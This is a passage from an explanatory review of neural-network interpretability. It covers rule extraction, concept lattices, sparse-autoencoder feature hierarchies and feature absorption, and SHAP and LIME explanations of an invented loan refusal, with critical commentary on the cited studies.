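The columns also need names, since "neuron 13 not above 0" means nothing to a reader. Hirth and Hanika collected the fruits' colours, shapes and biological families and searched for combinations of these that match a group of neurons. They found that fruits that are not brown, stained, orange or star-shaped have neuron 13 at or below its threshold. A second rule, that a fruit is orange if neurons 9, 13 and 14 are all at or below their thresholds, held only about 54% of the time. Even perfect names would leave most of the network unexplained, because the method doesn't describe how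 the earlier layers turn pixels into the last 16 numbers.

### Cutting a network into cells

For a very small network, one can translate every layer. In *Triadic Concept Analysis for Logic Interpretation of Simple Artificial Networks*, Schmitt (2026) uses the fact that a ReLU unit either passes its sum on unchanged, in which case it is on, or outputs zero. Once we know which units are on, the rest of the network is a single weighted sum. Inputs that turn on the same units form a *cell*.

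The drinks network above has three cells, because its two units can't both be on. If only unit 1 is on, the output is alcoholic − sparkling. If only unit 2 is on, it is sparkling − alcoholic, and if both are off, it is zero. These three formulas describe the network exactly. Each additional unit can double the number of cells, so a network with five units has at most 32 cells and one with thirty could have more than a billion, though many of these may be empty.

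Schmitt turns the sums into logic by giving the network one input for every complete combination of features instead of one for each feature. Two features have four combinations: neither, only the first, only the second, and both. If the features are degrees between 0 and 1 rather than yes-or-no values, each combination also has a degree. For an object with the values 0.8 and 0.1, the degree of "only the first" is 0.8 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.72.

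Within a cell, every combination has one weight. Schmitt rescales the weights, rounds them down to whole numbers and writes these in binary, as in his example:

| Combination | Weight | Rescaled and rounded | Digit worth 2 | Digit worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −8 | 0 | | |
| Only the second | 3 | 3 | x | x |
| Only the first | 6 | 3 | x | x |
| Both | 2 | 2 | x | |

With several cells, the crosses form a three-dimensional table of cells, combinations and binary digits. *Triadic concept analysis* extends formal concept analysis to such tables. In an ordinary table, a formal concept is a rectangle filled with crosses that can't be enlarged, once the rows and columns are suitably reordered. A triadic concept is the three-dimensional equivalent, a box. A program chooses the box with the highest total value, deletes its crosses and repeats until no crosses are left.

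The example has only one cell and yields two boxes. One box covers "only the first" and "only the second" with both digits, so "exactly one of the two features" is worth 3 points. The other covers "both" with one digit, so "both features" is worth 2 points. Rounding removed the difference between the original weights of 3 and 6, but more digits would preserve it.

Schmitt tested the method on data about whether people donate blood. The four features were the months since a person's last donation, the months since the first, the number of donations and the total amount of blood. The network had 16 inputs, one for each combination, and five ReLU units. The network and its translation with seven binary digits were both 74% accurate on a set of 356 people, half of them donors.

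The resulting logic was less readable than the network's small size would suggest. Schmitt picked out four boxes that cover the five most important cells, which contain 305 of the 356 people. Each box was at least 70% accurate on its own group. One is "a recent last donation, many donations, a large total, and a recent first donation". But Schmitt calls two of the others hard to interpret, and their trees have six and seven separate ways of reaching a yes. One of those ways requires many donations but a small total amount of blood, which seems an unlikely combination.

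The method also can't scale far in this form, because every additional feature doubles the number of inputs. Five cells with 16 weights each have only 80 weights in total, which would fit on one page without any logic, but twenty features would need more than a million inputs.

### A claim of equivalence

In *Deriving equivalent symbol-based decision models from feedforward neural networks*, Seidel and Borghoff (2025) claim to go further and derive a decision tree equivalent to the network. Their program runs the network on an input and records every neuron's value. It then works backwards from the output, keeping only the connections that contribute enough to the next neuron. Each remaining neuron becomes a branch, labelled with the input values that activated it. The program repeats this for every available input and merges the resulting paths into a tree.

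The tree should not be called equivalent to the network, because discarding small contributions can make the two differ. In the unit that needs at least five of ten features, if an input has exactly five, each contributes 20%. If the program kept only contributions of at least 25%, it would discard all five. Seidel and Borghoff's prototype has sliders for these cut-offs, and they write that a higher setting makes the paths clearer but lowers accuracy, which is the usual trade-off between size and fidelity.

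Seidel and Borghoff's worked examples are tiny, such as a network with three inputs, four hidden neurons and three outputs. Their prototype can also load image networks, but they give no fidelity figures and leave such measurements to future work.

### Exact or short

A common objection to these methods is that an exact translation of a large network is as unreadable as the network, while a short one describes a different classifier. Towell and Shavlik recognised part of the problem in 1993, when they wrote that one can't limit how the extracted rules will differ from a network of reasonable complexity unless one copies a unit and all its connections.

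The length of an exact translation depends on what the network computes, not on how many weights it has, so the claim about exact translations is too sweeping. A network with a million weights could learn exactly "alcoholic or caffeinic", and those three words would then be a complete translation. The recovered rule that exactly two of six conditions hold is an actual example, though an artificial one. The length also depends on the form of the rules, since the same unit takes 252 ordinary rules or one M-of-N rule.

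But there is little reason to expect this for large networks trained on difficult data. The extractions that covered a whole network were of networks with at most 40 hidden units or about 3,000 connections, and those from the larger image networks covered only the last layer. It is also hard to tell whether a translation is exact. A rule such as "caffeinic, therefore yes" holds for the network only if "caffeinic" is a sufficient reason, and checking that is coNP-complete for multilayer networks. Agreement on a sample of inputs can't prove that a translation is exact, as the example of perceptron C showed.

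A short translation usually describes a different classifier from the network, but how much this matters depends on which one the lender uses. If the lender replaces the network with the extracted tree, the tree's fidelity to the network is irrelevant because the tree makes the decisions. Rule extraction is then a way of training a readable model, and Craven and Shavlik's results suggest it can be a good one. On the heart disease data, the extracted tree was 10.8 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary tree and 2.7 points less accurate than the network.

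If the network stays in use, the same tree is only a post-hoc explanation, with the weaknesses Rudin described. The tree would give the wrong outcome for 59 people in every thousand. An explanation of a single decision is easier to produce because it does not have to describe the whole network.

A translation can also be short and exact if it is incomplete. The rule "any drink that is neither hot nor sparkling gets a yes" is always true of perceptron C. It covers only four of the sixteen possible drinks, but one of them is still water, so a reader can tell from this rule alone that something is wrong with C.

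## Can networks be built around concept hierarchies, and do trained ones contain them?

A concept lattice looks a little like a neural network, since its diagram consists of layers of circles joined by lines. One can build the lattice first and turn it into a network, rather than train a network and extract a lattice from it. *On Neural Network Architecture Based on Concept Lattices* (Kuznetsov, Makhazhanov and Ushakov, 2017) proposes this as a remedy for two problems. The first is that a designer has to choose the number of neurons, and a network with too many is likely to overfit, learning accidents of the training data. The second is that the finished network is hard to interpret.

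In such a network, each hidden neuron represents a formal concept, and the lines of the diagram become the connections. In the drinks lattice, the neuron for "nonalcoholic, hot, caffeinic" would receive values from the neurons for "nonalcoholic, hot" and "nonalcoholic, caffeinic", the two concepts directly above it in the diagram. The lattice determines the number of neurons and their connections, so training only has to find the weights.

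### Ten concepts as neurons

Most concept lattices have too many concepts to build a network from. In *Training Neural Networks Based on Formal Concepts* (2024), Kuznetsov and Zueva shrank the data table before building the lattice and then kept only ten concepts.

The first step is to sort the features into groups with a common meaning. For a bank, gender, marital status and number of dependants might form the group "personal information", while education and income form "ability to repay". For each group of features, a clustering program then puts similar applicants together. The clusters become the columns of a new yes-or-no table, in which each applicant has a cross for every cluster they belong to.

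Unlike the concepts described so far, those that Kuznetsov and Zueva build from this table join features by "or" instead of "and". A *monotone* concept contains every object that has at least one of its features, and its features are all those that occur in no other object. For example, "alcoholic" and "caffeinic" occur only in coffee, wine, beer, cola and champagne, and each of these drinks has at least one of the two. They form a monotone concept that contains exactly the drinks labelled yes. The ordinary lattice has no concept with exactly these five drinks, because they share no feature.

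A program then looks for stable concepts and scores each one as a classifier that labels every object in the concept as positive. The ten highest-scoring concepts become hidden neurons. For the drinks, the top concept would already be a perfect classifier, so the network could not improve on it.

Kuznetsov and Zueva tried four clustering programs and two ways of scoring concepts on three small datasets. This table compares the eight combinations with the best score of any other method, such as logistic regression or XGBoost. Scores are F1 averaged over the two classes, weighted by class size.

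| Data | Rows | Lattice network | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan approval | 690 | 0.79 to 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Wine quality | 4,898 | 0.69 to 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Breast X-rays | 961 | 0.73 to 0.79 | 0.84 |

Kuznetsov and Zueva suggest that the loan features suit the method because they fall into meaningful groups more easily. This may be true, but the method's large margin on loans is somewhat suspect because something probably went wrong in the comparison. Naive Bayes, one of the competing methods, scored 0.19 there before clustering, although a classifier that always gives the more common answer can't score below 0.33. They also list TabNet, an ordinary neural network, among the methods they tested but report no score for it, so the results can't show how much accuracy a network loses when a lattice determines its shape.

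The names of the neurons in the finished network describe their connections but not the weights on them. Suppose a neuron named "alcoholic or caffeinic" has connections from only those two features. Training may give the connections weights of +2 and −2. Caffeine then lowers the neuron's value, while a reader who trusted the name would expect caffeine to raise it. The name does guarantee that the neuron ignores features it has no connection to, so, unlike perceptron C, this neuron can't use "hot" or "sparkling".

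The clusters are also hard to interpret. A reader may learn that belonging to the second cluster for "ability to repay" counted in an applicant's favour, but still has to find out what the people in that cluster have in common.

### Training a network from general to specific

Concept bottleneck models for photographs have a single layer of named values, just before the final decision. In *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning* (2026), Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues spread the named values over several depths of the network, with general features early and specific ones late. They use a formal concept lattice to determine the depth of each feature.

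The rows of their table are classes, such as animal species, and the columns are features of those classes. For each level of the resulting lattice, the network has to learn the set of all features that appear in that level's intents and, for each picture, the group of every class that shares a concept at that level with the correct class.

For a photograph of coffee, the drinks lattice would narrow the group in three steps. At the level of "nonalcoholic" and "sparkling", coffee belongs only to "nonalcoholic", so the group is herb tea, coffee, mineral water and cola. One level down, coffee shares "nonalcoholic, hot" with herb tea and "nonalcoholic, caffeinic" with cola, which leaves those three drinks. At the next level, only coffee remains.

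A program decides which block of layers in the network should learn which lattice level. It sorts the training pictures into clusters according to a block's output and calculates the average number of classes per cluster. It then assigns the block a level whose concepts cover about as many classes. For instance, an early block whose clusters average twenty classes gets a level whose concepts cover roughly twenty.

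Each chosen block has an attachment that scores the named features and then uses only these features to score the classes. The network multiplies each class's score by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the previous stage. According to Vemuri and colleagues, later stages rarely restore a class that an early stage has ruled out.

They tested the method on three image datasets. The first covers 50 animal species and has 85 features chosen by experts, and its lattice has 64,315 concepts on 26 levels. The other two, CIFAR100 and a subset of ImageNet, have 100 classes each and 700 features proposed by a language model. Their lattices are much smaller, with 915 and 1,593 concepts, because a typical class has fewer than twenty of the 700 features. Although all three lattices have at least ten levels, the models in the main comparison used only two.

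| Pictures | Lattice-trained model | Plain concept bottleneck | Best of ten concept-based rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 91.9% | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| Animals | 92.1% | 90.4% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR100 | 79.5% | 76.6% | 79.1% |

All the models compared with the lattice also have named concepts, so these figures show that it improves on a plain bottleneck but don't show that it matches an unrestricted network. Vemuri and colleagues acknowledge that forcing a model to work through named concepts can limit its performance.

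It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the lattice itself. The ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 29.0% when Vemuri and colleagues gave it wrong class groups half of the time, and to 29.2% when they switched off the training on features and groups altogether. The design seems to need that extra training to work at all, and false training data would harm most models, so the first drop may not show that the right order matters.

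A better comparison replaced the lattice with a two-level hierarchy written by GPT-4. The two versions differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point on each dataset, so a reasonable hierarchy from another source works about as well. Vemuri and colleagues argue that the lattice version is still preferable because it has less leakage. To test this, they switched off 1% of the features at random. On the ImageNet pictures, the lattice version's accuracy fell from 91.9% to 60.6%, while the GPT-4 version's fell only from 91.5% to 89.2%. They conclude that the GPT-4 version must be using information that the feature names don't mention. However, a model without leakage would also stay accurate if several features pointed to the same class, because it wouldn't depend on any one of them.

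The names themselves may be unreliable. With the most accurate settings on ImageNet, the feature scores were right 88.5% of the time. Giving the features more weight in training raised this to 95.2%, but the model then misclassified three or four more pictures in every hundred. If these percentages are the share of correct yes-or-no scores, even the higher one is poor. An average class has 18 of the 700 features, so a model that marked every feature as absent would be right about 97% of the time.

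The stages do make mistakes easier to locate. If the model calls a dog an elephant, a user can see at which stage it dropped "dog" and correct the feature scores there. On misclassified ImageNet pictures, correcting the scores at that stage fixed more mistakes than correcting them at the last stage. But the user can't see how the network computes a score for "has fur" from the pixels, because that computation is still in the learned weights.

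### A lattice inside a language model

The networks above were designed with a hierarchy. A language model is trained on text without being given a lattice, yet it can identify a spaniel as a dog. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) proposes that such models store their knowledge of categories in a form that contains a concept lattice.

The proposal starts from an older idea, the *linear representation hypothesis*. A language model represents a word or phrase as a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. According to the hypothesis, a feature such as "can fly" corresponds to a direction in this space. To decide whether a thing has the feature, one measures how far its point lies in that direction and compares the result with a threshold:

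object has feature m if **v** · **d**ₘ ≥ τₘ

Here **v** is the object's list of numbers, **d**ₘ is the feature's direction and τₘ is its threshold. This is the formula of a perceptron. The points that pass the test fill a *half-space*, everything on one side of a flat boundary. A concept with several features is the region where their half-spaces overlap. Adding a feature never enlarges the region, just as adding a feature to an intent never adds drinks.

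Recording which objects pass which tests gives a table of crosses, and every such table has a concept lattice. Xiong states this as a theorem and acknowledges in the proof that, once the crosses are fixed, the rest is a standard result of formal concept analysis. The theorem would therefore hold even for a language model with random weights, or for directions and thresholds chosen at random. It shows that the proposal is consistent but provides no evidence about what language models contain. That evidence has to come from how well the resulting structure matches one that people made independently.

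Xiong used WordNet, a database in which people ordered English word meanings by the relation "is a kind of". The five datasets cover animals, plants, food, events and cognition. WordNet doesn't list features, so GPT-4o proposed them and marked which objects have which. Xiong then calculated, for each feature in each of three open language models with seven or eight billion parameters, the direction that best separates the objects with the feature from those without it. The threshold lies halfway between the averages of the two groups.

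One test measured how well the half-spaces reproduce GPT-4o's crosses. Another measured how well they predict WordNet's order. To judge whether A is a kind of B, Xiong calculates how far A has the features that are strong in B. With plain yes-or-no features, this would be the share of B's features that A also has. Coffee has both of herb tea's features, so "coffee is a kind of herb tea" would score 1. Herb tea has two of coffee's three, so the reverse would score 0.67. (Coffee isn't a kind of herb tea, of course, but the drinks table has no column that says so.)

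These are the F1 scores, out of 100, for Meta's Llama 3.1. The last column shows the scores for a simpler method that uses only average positions in the space.

| Dataset | GPT-4o's crosses | WordNet's order | WordNet's order, simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 82.5 | 77.1 | 66.7 |
| Plants | 82.4 | 70.4 | 63.8 |
| Food | 80.1 | 75.4 | 55.7 |
| Events | 71.5 | 68.3 | 59.1 |
| Cognition | 75.0 | 69.6 | 56.8 |

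Google's Gemma gave similar results. Mistral's were lower, and its score of 57.1 on plants was below the simpler method's 60.5. Larger versions of Llama did a little better on concrete things and much better on events and cognition. Xiong suspects that abstract categories depend on features that people can't perceive directly and that small models represent less well.

The match with WordNet is well above chance, so the models contain a good deal of information about categories. But GPT-4o's labels determined which directions to look for, and a sensible list of animal features already has much of what is needed to order the animals. It would help to know how well GPT-4o's table alone predicts WordNet. If it does much better than the half-spaces, the order may come more from the labels than from the geometry.

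Xiong also tried to combine concepts, with less convincing results. In a lattice, the most general concept below both "horse" and "zebra" should contain only animals that are both, but the top answers for this combination were horse, pony, stallion, mare and foal. Xiong defines the combination as having the features of both concepts, but the formula used in the tests keeps the smaller of the two values for each feature. The result is closer to what horses and zebras have in common, which may explain the odd answers.

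### Why general features fall silent

One can also look for categories without giving the search a list of features. Because of superposition, researchers often use sparse autoencoders for this instead of single neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that receives the first one's internal values **x** and computes

**a** = ReLU(W**x** + **b**)

which is a much longer list than **x**. It then tries to reconstruct **x** from **a**. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and charges a price for the sum of the values in **a**, so most of them end up at zero. Another version simply keeps the *k* largest values and sets the others to zero. Each entry of **a** is a learned feature, and researchers name it by looking at the inputs that activate it.

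The autoencoder's penalty on activity causes a problem for hierarchies. Suppose a network represents wine by an "alcohol" direction, and champagne by the same direction plus a "champagne" direction, where both directions have length one and are at right angles. The autoencoder could describe champagne with two learned features, "alcoholic" and "champagne", each with the value 1, for a total penalty of 2. Or its champagne feature could point halfway between the two directions and have the value 1.41, with "alcoholic" at zero. This reconstructs champagne just as accurately, but the penalty is only 1.41.

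Training favours solutions with fewer active features, so the feature that researchers have named "alcoholic" responds to wine and beer but not to champagne. This is called *feature absorption*, because the specific "champagne" feature has absorbed the general one's role. A reader who relied on the names would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't represent champagne as alcoholic. In a lattice built from the active features, champagne would not be below "alcoholic".

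### Seven requirements for a hierarchy

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, wrote down what such a hierarchy should satisfy before testing for it. Their example has "tennis" as the general feature and "tennis racket" and "tennis serve" as specific ones. They require that:

- each learned feature corresponds to something a person can understand;
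- a specific feature covers a narrower range of pictures than the general one above it;
- the specific features under the same general one resemble each other;
- "tennis" is active whenever "tennis racket" is;
- "tennis" is usually at least as strong as "tennis racket" when both are active;
- "tennis" rarely appears without one of its specific features;
- the values of "tennis" and of its specific features rise and fall together.

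The last of these is meant to detect what Grandien and colleagues call *soft absorption*, a milder kind of absorption in which a strong specific feature weakens the general one without turning it off.

Grandien and colleagues trained six types of sparse autoencoder, most of them designed to encourage hierarchies, on the internal values of three image models. Only one type, H-SAE, has a built-in hierarchy, so they constructed one for each of the others afterwards. They placed feature A above feature B if A was active in at least 90% of the cases where B was, counting strong activity more heavily. Then they removed small isolated groups of features, as well as any feature with too many others below it.

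For the image model CLIP, the resulting hierarchy contained about 2,100 of a standard autoencoder's 6,144 features. The general features covered a wider range of pictures than the specific ones, and features under the same general feature were similar. But the strengths of specific and general features varied almost independently, and general features often appeared alone. Most of the hierarchies had little below their second level, but one type of autoencoder, trained with several different limits on the number of active features, had more than 1,100 features at the third level or below.

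H-SAE has a built-in hierarchy in which each of 361 general features has sixteen specific ones below it. The general and specific features were reliably active together because the design forces them to be. However, the specific features hardly ever covered a narrower range of pictures than the general ones, though by chance they would do so about half the time. Forcing features into a hierarchy therefore produced the expected activity, but did not give the features the meanings a hierarchy requires.

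Some of the groups that Grandien and colleagues found are sensible, such as one with chickens under birds, and roosters, hens and eggs under chickens. The same group also contains angels, presumably because they have wings. Another general feature covers both swimming pools and billiard tables. Grandien and colleagues explain that CLIP learned from pictures with captions, and English uses "pool" for both. Someone naming this feature from its strongest pictures might see only swimmers and call it "water".

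They scored the hierarchies automatically, using similarity between pictures in place of human judgement. They also recommend that people inspect the hierarchies, which seems wise given the example of the angels.

### When wine looks like a kind of beer

In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied formal concept analysis directly to sparse autoencoders. They used a table in which the rows are inputs, the columns are learned features, and a cross means that the input activates the feature. Hirth and Hanika built a similar table from the last layer of image networks.

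Zhang and colleagues locate a human category in this table by applying the two derivation operators in turn. The first finds the features that the category's examples share, and the second finds all the inputs that have those features. If these inputs include all of another category, the first category appears to be the second one's parent.

This can go wrong, for example, when one learned feature is active for drinks with more than 3% alcohol and another for drinks with more than 10%. Beer, at 5%, activates only the first, while wine, at 12%, activates both. All beers and wines therefore share beer's feature, but only wines share both of wine's features. This places wine below beer in the lattice, as if wine were a kind of beer, although the order reflects only their alcoholic strength.

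Zhang and colleagues observed this on artificial data made of overlapping clusters of points on a plane. None of the clusters was a subcategory of another, yet the lattice had parents and children. The region for a cluster near the middle contained 92–95% of the neighbouring cluster further out, while the outer cluster's region contained only 70–73% of the middle one. This is probably because each feature learned by the simpler type of autoencoder is active on one side of a straight line. If a middle cluster is on the active side, everything further out often is too, much as the 3% threshold for beer also includes wine.

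Such regions are easy to misname. Suppose a learned feature covers drinks with more than 3% alcohol, and the data contain 100 beers and 150 wines. "Wine" fits this feature better than "beer", with an F1 score of 0.75 against 0.57, even though no other learned feature covers the beers. In the artificial data, the best-fitting name was wrong 80–83% of the time for parents, the general categories a reader would look at first to get an overview, and less than 5% of the time for children.

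The artificial data has only two dimensions, so Zhang and colleagues also examined 36 sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. They grouped pieces of text by their starting letters, which gives the categories an undisputed order because every piece that starts with "st" also starts with "s". For each category, they took the most selective learned feature that was active on at least 70% of its members.

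Only 5% of the features found for single letters matched the letter closely. The feature for "b" was also active for "getBean" and "listBox", so it seems to detect something like a *b* near the start. One written rule for this feature scored 0.93 on held-out examples, high enough for someone to trust it, but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary.

The features mostly did not preserve the order of the categories. Of the 58,104 pairs in which one category contains another, only 0.8% had a feature for the smaller category that was properly inside the feature for the larger one. In 39% of the pairs, both categories had the same feature, and in 29%, neither feature contained the other. Text starting with "tw" ended up under "w" instead of "t" because the feature for *w* near the start was the more selective one that covered it.

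Absorption also differed from the usual description, because nearly every absorbing feature only partly overlapped its supposed parent instead of lying inside it. In one autoencoder, the feature for "s" missed 682 pieces of text that start with that letter, and a feature for "st" was active on 306 of them. But the "st" feature was also active on "estanding", which doesn't start with "s". When an autoencoder allowed more features to be active at once, the general features missed relevant text less often, but they also became active on more unrelated text.

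Starting from the learned features instead of from human categories gave better results. For each feature, Zhang and colleagues looked for the most selective other feature that was active on most of the inputs that activated the first. When this broader feature was active on less than 1% of the text, the pair was a true "is a kind of" relation about 70% of the time. For example, features for Reuters and CNN were under one for news media. However, 87% of the features had only a much broader one above them. The autoencoders therefore contain some real hierarchy, but it covers a minority of their features and often differs from what a person would expect.

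### Testing whether a network uses its hierarchy

The lattice of eleven concepts correctly describes the drinks that perceptron A takes as inputs, but A does not use it. A's total depends only on "alcoholic" and "caffeinic". When a cup of coffee goes cold, it moves from the concept "nonalcoholic, hot, caffeinic" to "nonalcoholic, caffeinic", but A's total stays the same.

A classifier might first decide whether a drink is alcoholic and look for caffeine only if it isn't. Changing the result of the first step then changes whether the classifier looks for caffeine. This suggests a general test for a hierarchy, which is to change a value at the general level and check whether the specific results change as the hierarchy implies while unrelated ones stay the same.

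Vemuri and colleagues' model meets part of this test by design, because the class scores from an early stage multiply those of the next. Their corrections also showed that changing early features can change the final answer. It is still uncertain whether the label "has fur" at that early stage corresponds to having fur.

For language models, the definition of linear representation that Xiong starts from already includes a test of this kind, since moving a point in a feature's direction must make that feature more likely and leave unrelated features unchanged. Xiong measures where the points are but doesn't move them. One could shift the point for coffee across the boundary for "alcoholic" and check whether the model starts to warn against driving after a cup while still describing the coffee as hot.

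Grandien and colleagues based their hierarchies on which features are active together, and Zhang and colleagues also compared sets of active inputs. Neither method can replace an intervention, but absorption makes interventions on learned features harder to interpret. If somebody switches off "alcoholic" to see whether the network uses it for champagne, nothing will happen, because the feature was already off. The network may still be using the fact that champagne contains alcohol, but getting it from the champagne feature.

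## What reasons can be given to a person whom a classifier turns down?

Suppose a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who spends 45% of her income on debt payments, has been in her job for one year, has made one late payment in the past year and has savings worth four months of expenses. The reasons the bank can give her depend on which classifier it used, even if every classifier it could have used would have led to a refusal. The applicant, the models below and their numbers are invented.

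### One refusal, three models

A rule list might look like this:

1. If the applicant has made three or more late payments in the past year, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if debt payments exceed 40% of income and the applicant has been in the job for less than two years, refuse.
3. Otherwise, approve.

Rule 2 applies to her, so the bank can quote it. She can check both facts and see that either cutting her debt payments to 40% of income or waiting another year would change the result.

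A point score might give up to 100 points and require 55 for approval:

| Feature | Points available | Her points | Below the maximum | Average applicant | Below the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 30 for none, 15 for one or two, 0 for more | 15 | 15 | 28 | 13 |
| Debt payments | 30 up to 20% of income, 20 up to 40%, 5 above that | 5 | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Time in the job | 20 from five years, 12 from two years, 0 below that | 0 | 20 | 9 | 9 |
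| Savings | 20 for at least three months of expenses, 10 for less | 20 | 0 | 14 | −6 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 60 | 66 | 26 |

The usual reasons to give are the features on which she lost the most points. But she lost the most on debt payments if the bank measures from the maximum, and on late payments if it measures from the average applicant. The official commentary on Regulation B, the American rule on refusal notices, accepts a comparison with the average applicant or with applicants who only just passed.

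She also can't tell from her largest losses what she should change. She needs 15 more points. Cutting her debt payments to 40% of income would add exactly 15, and so would a year without late payments. A second year in her job would add only 12, although time in the job is where she falls second-furthest below the maximum. The bank can avoid this problem by sending her the whole table.

The third model is a neural network that estimates the risk of default. The bank refuses anyone above 20%. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that the network uses only two features:

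| | Two years or more in the job | Less than two years |
|---|---|---|
| Debt payments up to 40% | 4% | 4% |
| Debt payments above 40% | 8% | 32% |

Her risk is 32%. With a real network, the bank would have no such table, only the weights and the ability to run the network on any input. The bank would probably explain the refusal with an *attribution*, which gives each feature a number meant to measure its contribution to the result. The two best-known attribution methods are SHAP and LIME.

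### Sharing out 20 percentage points

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses the Shapley value, the formula from game theory that gave all six features of a chicken equal credit in an earlier example. Suppose the four combinations in the table are equally common. The average risk is then 12%, so there are 20 percentage points to explain. To share them out, one adds her features one at a time and averages over whatever is still unknown:

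- With neither feature known, the average is 12%.
- With only her debt payments known, it is 20%, halfway between 8% and 32%.
- With only her time in the job known, it is 18%, halfway between 4% and 32%.
- With both known, it is 32%.

If debt payments come first, they add 8 points and time in the job adds 12. In the other order, time in the job adds 6 and debt payments add 14. Averaging over the two orders gives 11 points for debt payments and 9 for time in the job, which add up to 20.

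With *p* features, the value of feature *j* is

φⱼ = Σ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S of the other features, and v(S) is the average output when the features in S have the applicant's values. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before *j*. With twenty features, there are more than half a million such sets for each feature, so programs usually estimate the sum or exploit the structure of the model.

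A refusal letter could now state that high debt payments added 11 points to her risk and a short time in the job added 9. These figures are correct as averages, but they would mislead her if she subtracted them to see what would help. Removing the 9 points leaves 23%, and removing the 11 leaves 21%, both still above the limit. She would conclude that she has to change both features, when either change alone would get her approved, with a risk of 8% or 4%. The bank refused her because of the combination, which she could read in one line from rule 2 but not from the two numbers.

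SHAP adds no new information for the point score. When a model only adds up points, the version of SHAP used here assigns each feature a value equal to the applicant's points for that feature minus the average applicant's, which is the last column of the table with the signs reversed.

### A simple model fitted around one applicant

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) describes another method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), alongside SHAP. A program makes many altered copies of the applicant's data and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a simple *local surrogate model*, usually a weighted sum, to the results, counting the copies most similar to the original most heavily. The weights of this sum are the explanation.

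The result depends on how quickly a copy's influence falls with its distance from the applicant. The loan network allows only four possible copies. If all four count equally, the best weighted sum gives 16 points to high debt payments and 12 to a short time in the job. If the program leaves out the copy that differs from her in both features, the numbers become 28 and 24. Those are the true effects of changing one feature at a time, but together they imply that changing both would bring her risk to −20%. The applicant would need to know how the copies were weighted to interpret the numbers, and a refusal letter is unlikely to include that.

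In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) used three credit datasets to test how far LIME's explanations hold for other people. Their version of LIME gives explanations as short conditions, such as an income below some amount. When they applied these conditions to new applicants, the conditions wrongly predicted a refusal for 19.78%, 15.71% and 3.33% of the applicants whom the classifier had accepted. This is a harsh test, because LIME is only meant to describe the classifier near one applicant. But an applicant who reads "refused because income is below 5,000" will probably assume that the bank also refuses other people with the same income.

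### Credit for a feature that made no difference

SHAP can also give credit to the wrong feature. Take another invented network, which uses whether an applicant has savings and whether she has a guarantor, someone who promises to repay the loan if she can't:

| | Savings | No savings |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantor | 24% | 24% |
| No guarantor | 16% | 48% |

An applicant with both gets a refusal, because 24% is above the limit of 20%. Her savings made no difference, since the risk is 24% for everyone with a guarantor. "Guarantor" is therefore a sufficient reason for the refusal, and without the guarantor the bank would have approved her. (This is an odd thing for a network to learn, but an explanation is most useful when the network has learned something odd.)

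If the four combinations are equally common, the average risk is 28%. The guarantor lowers it from 28% to 24% when added first and raises it from 20% to 24% when added second, so its Shapley value is zero. Savings lower the average by 8 points when added first and change nothing when added second, so their value is −4 points. The explanation would list savings as the only feature with any effect.

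Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva proved in 2023 that Shapley values can give more credit to a feature that is irrelevant to a decision than to a relevant one. They call a feature irrelevant if it is in no minimal sufficient reason for the decision.

One reply is that Shapley values measure how her features move the estimate away from the average applicant's, and that savings do lower the risk across applicants as a whole. This is a fair defence of the formula, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know why the bank refused her.

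Changing the comparison is a more useful reply. If the bank compares her with an approved applicant who has savings and no guarantor, instead of with the average applicant, SHAP correctly gives the guarantor +8 and the savings zero. A bank that uses SHAP should therefore say whom it compared her with.

Marques-Silva and his colleagues later proposed changing the quantity that the formula divides. In one version, a set of features is worth 1 if it is a sufficient reason and 0 if it isn't. All the credit then goes to the guarantor. But sufficient reasons are hard to check for neural networks, so this fix may be slow for large networks.

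Overlapping features cause a separate problem, because different versions of SHAP can give different explanations for the same estimate. Suppose a network uses only income and estimates a risk of 30% for low incomes and 10% for others. Half of the applicants have low incomes, and they are exactly the applicants who live in the north of the city. One version of SHAP fills in the unknown features with values from the whole table, regardless of what is already known. A northerner with a low income then gets +10 percentage points for income and zero for district. Another version uses only people who match the known features. Knowing that she lives in the north then reveals her income, so income and district each get +5 points, although the network never uses the district.

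The version that ignores the overlap avoids this mistake, but only by running the network on people who don't exist, such as low earners in the south. Selbæk and Hammer compared two such versions for tree-based models and found almost no difference on average. Their comparison pooled many explanations, so it can't show how often the two versions would give the same applicant different reasons.

Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved a broader result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers every method, including SHAP, whose values add up to the model's output and that handles sums of models consistently. For sufficiently flexible models, such as neural networks, these methods may be no better than guessing at predicting how changing a feature would change the output. They recommend running the model on changed inputs instead. The bank could also use this approach to find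 out that a second year in the job would be enough.

All these examples involve honest mistakes. Such explanations can also be made to mislead on purpose.

### Rebuilding the model from its explanations

Selbæk and Hammer are more favourable to attributions. They argue that if an explanation describes how a model uses its features, one should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from it. They compute SHAP attributions for many training cases and sort the cases into about twenty groups by the value of one feature, such as age. The average attribution in each group becomes a point on a curve for that feature. To predict a new case, they read one value from each feature's curve and add the values. They fit only a constant, so the rebuilt model can't learn anything that the explanations left out.

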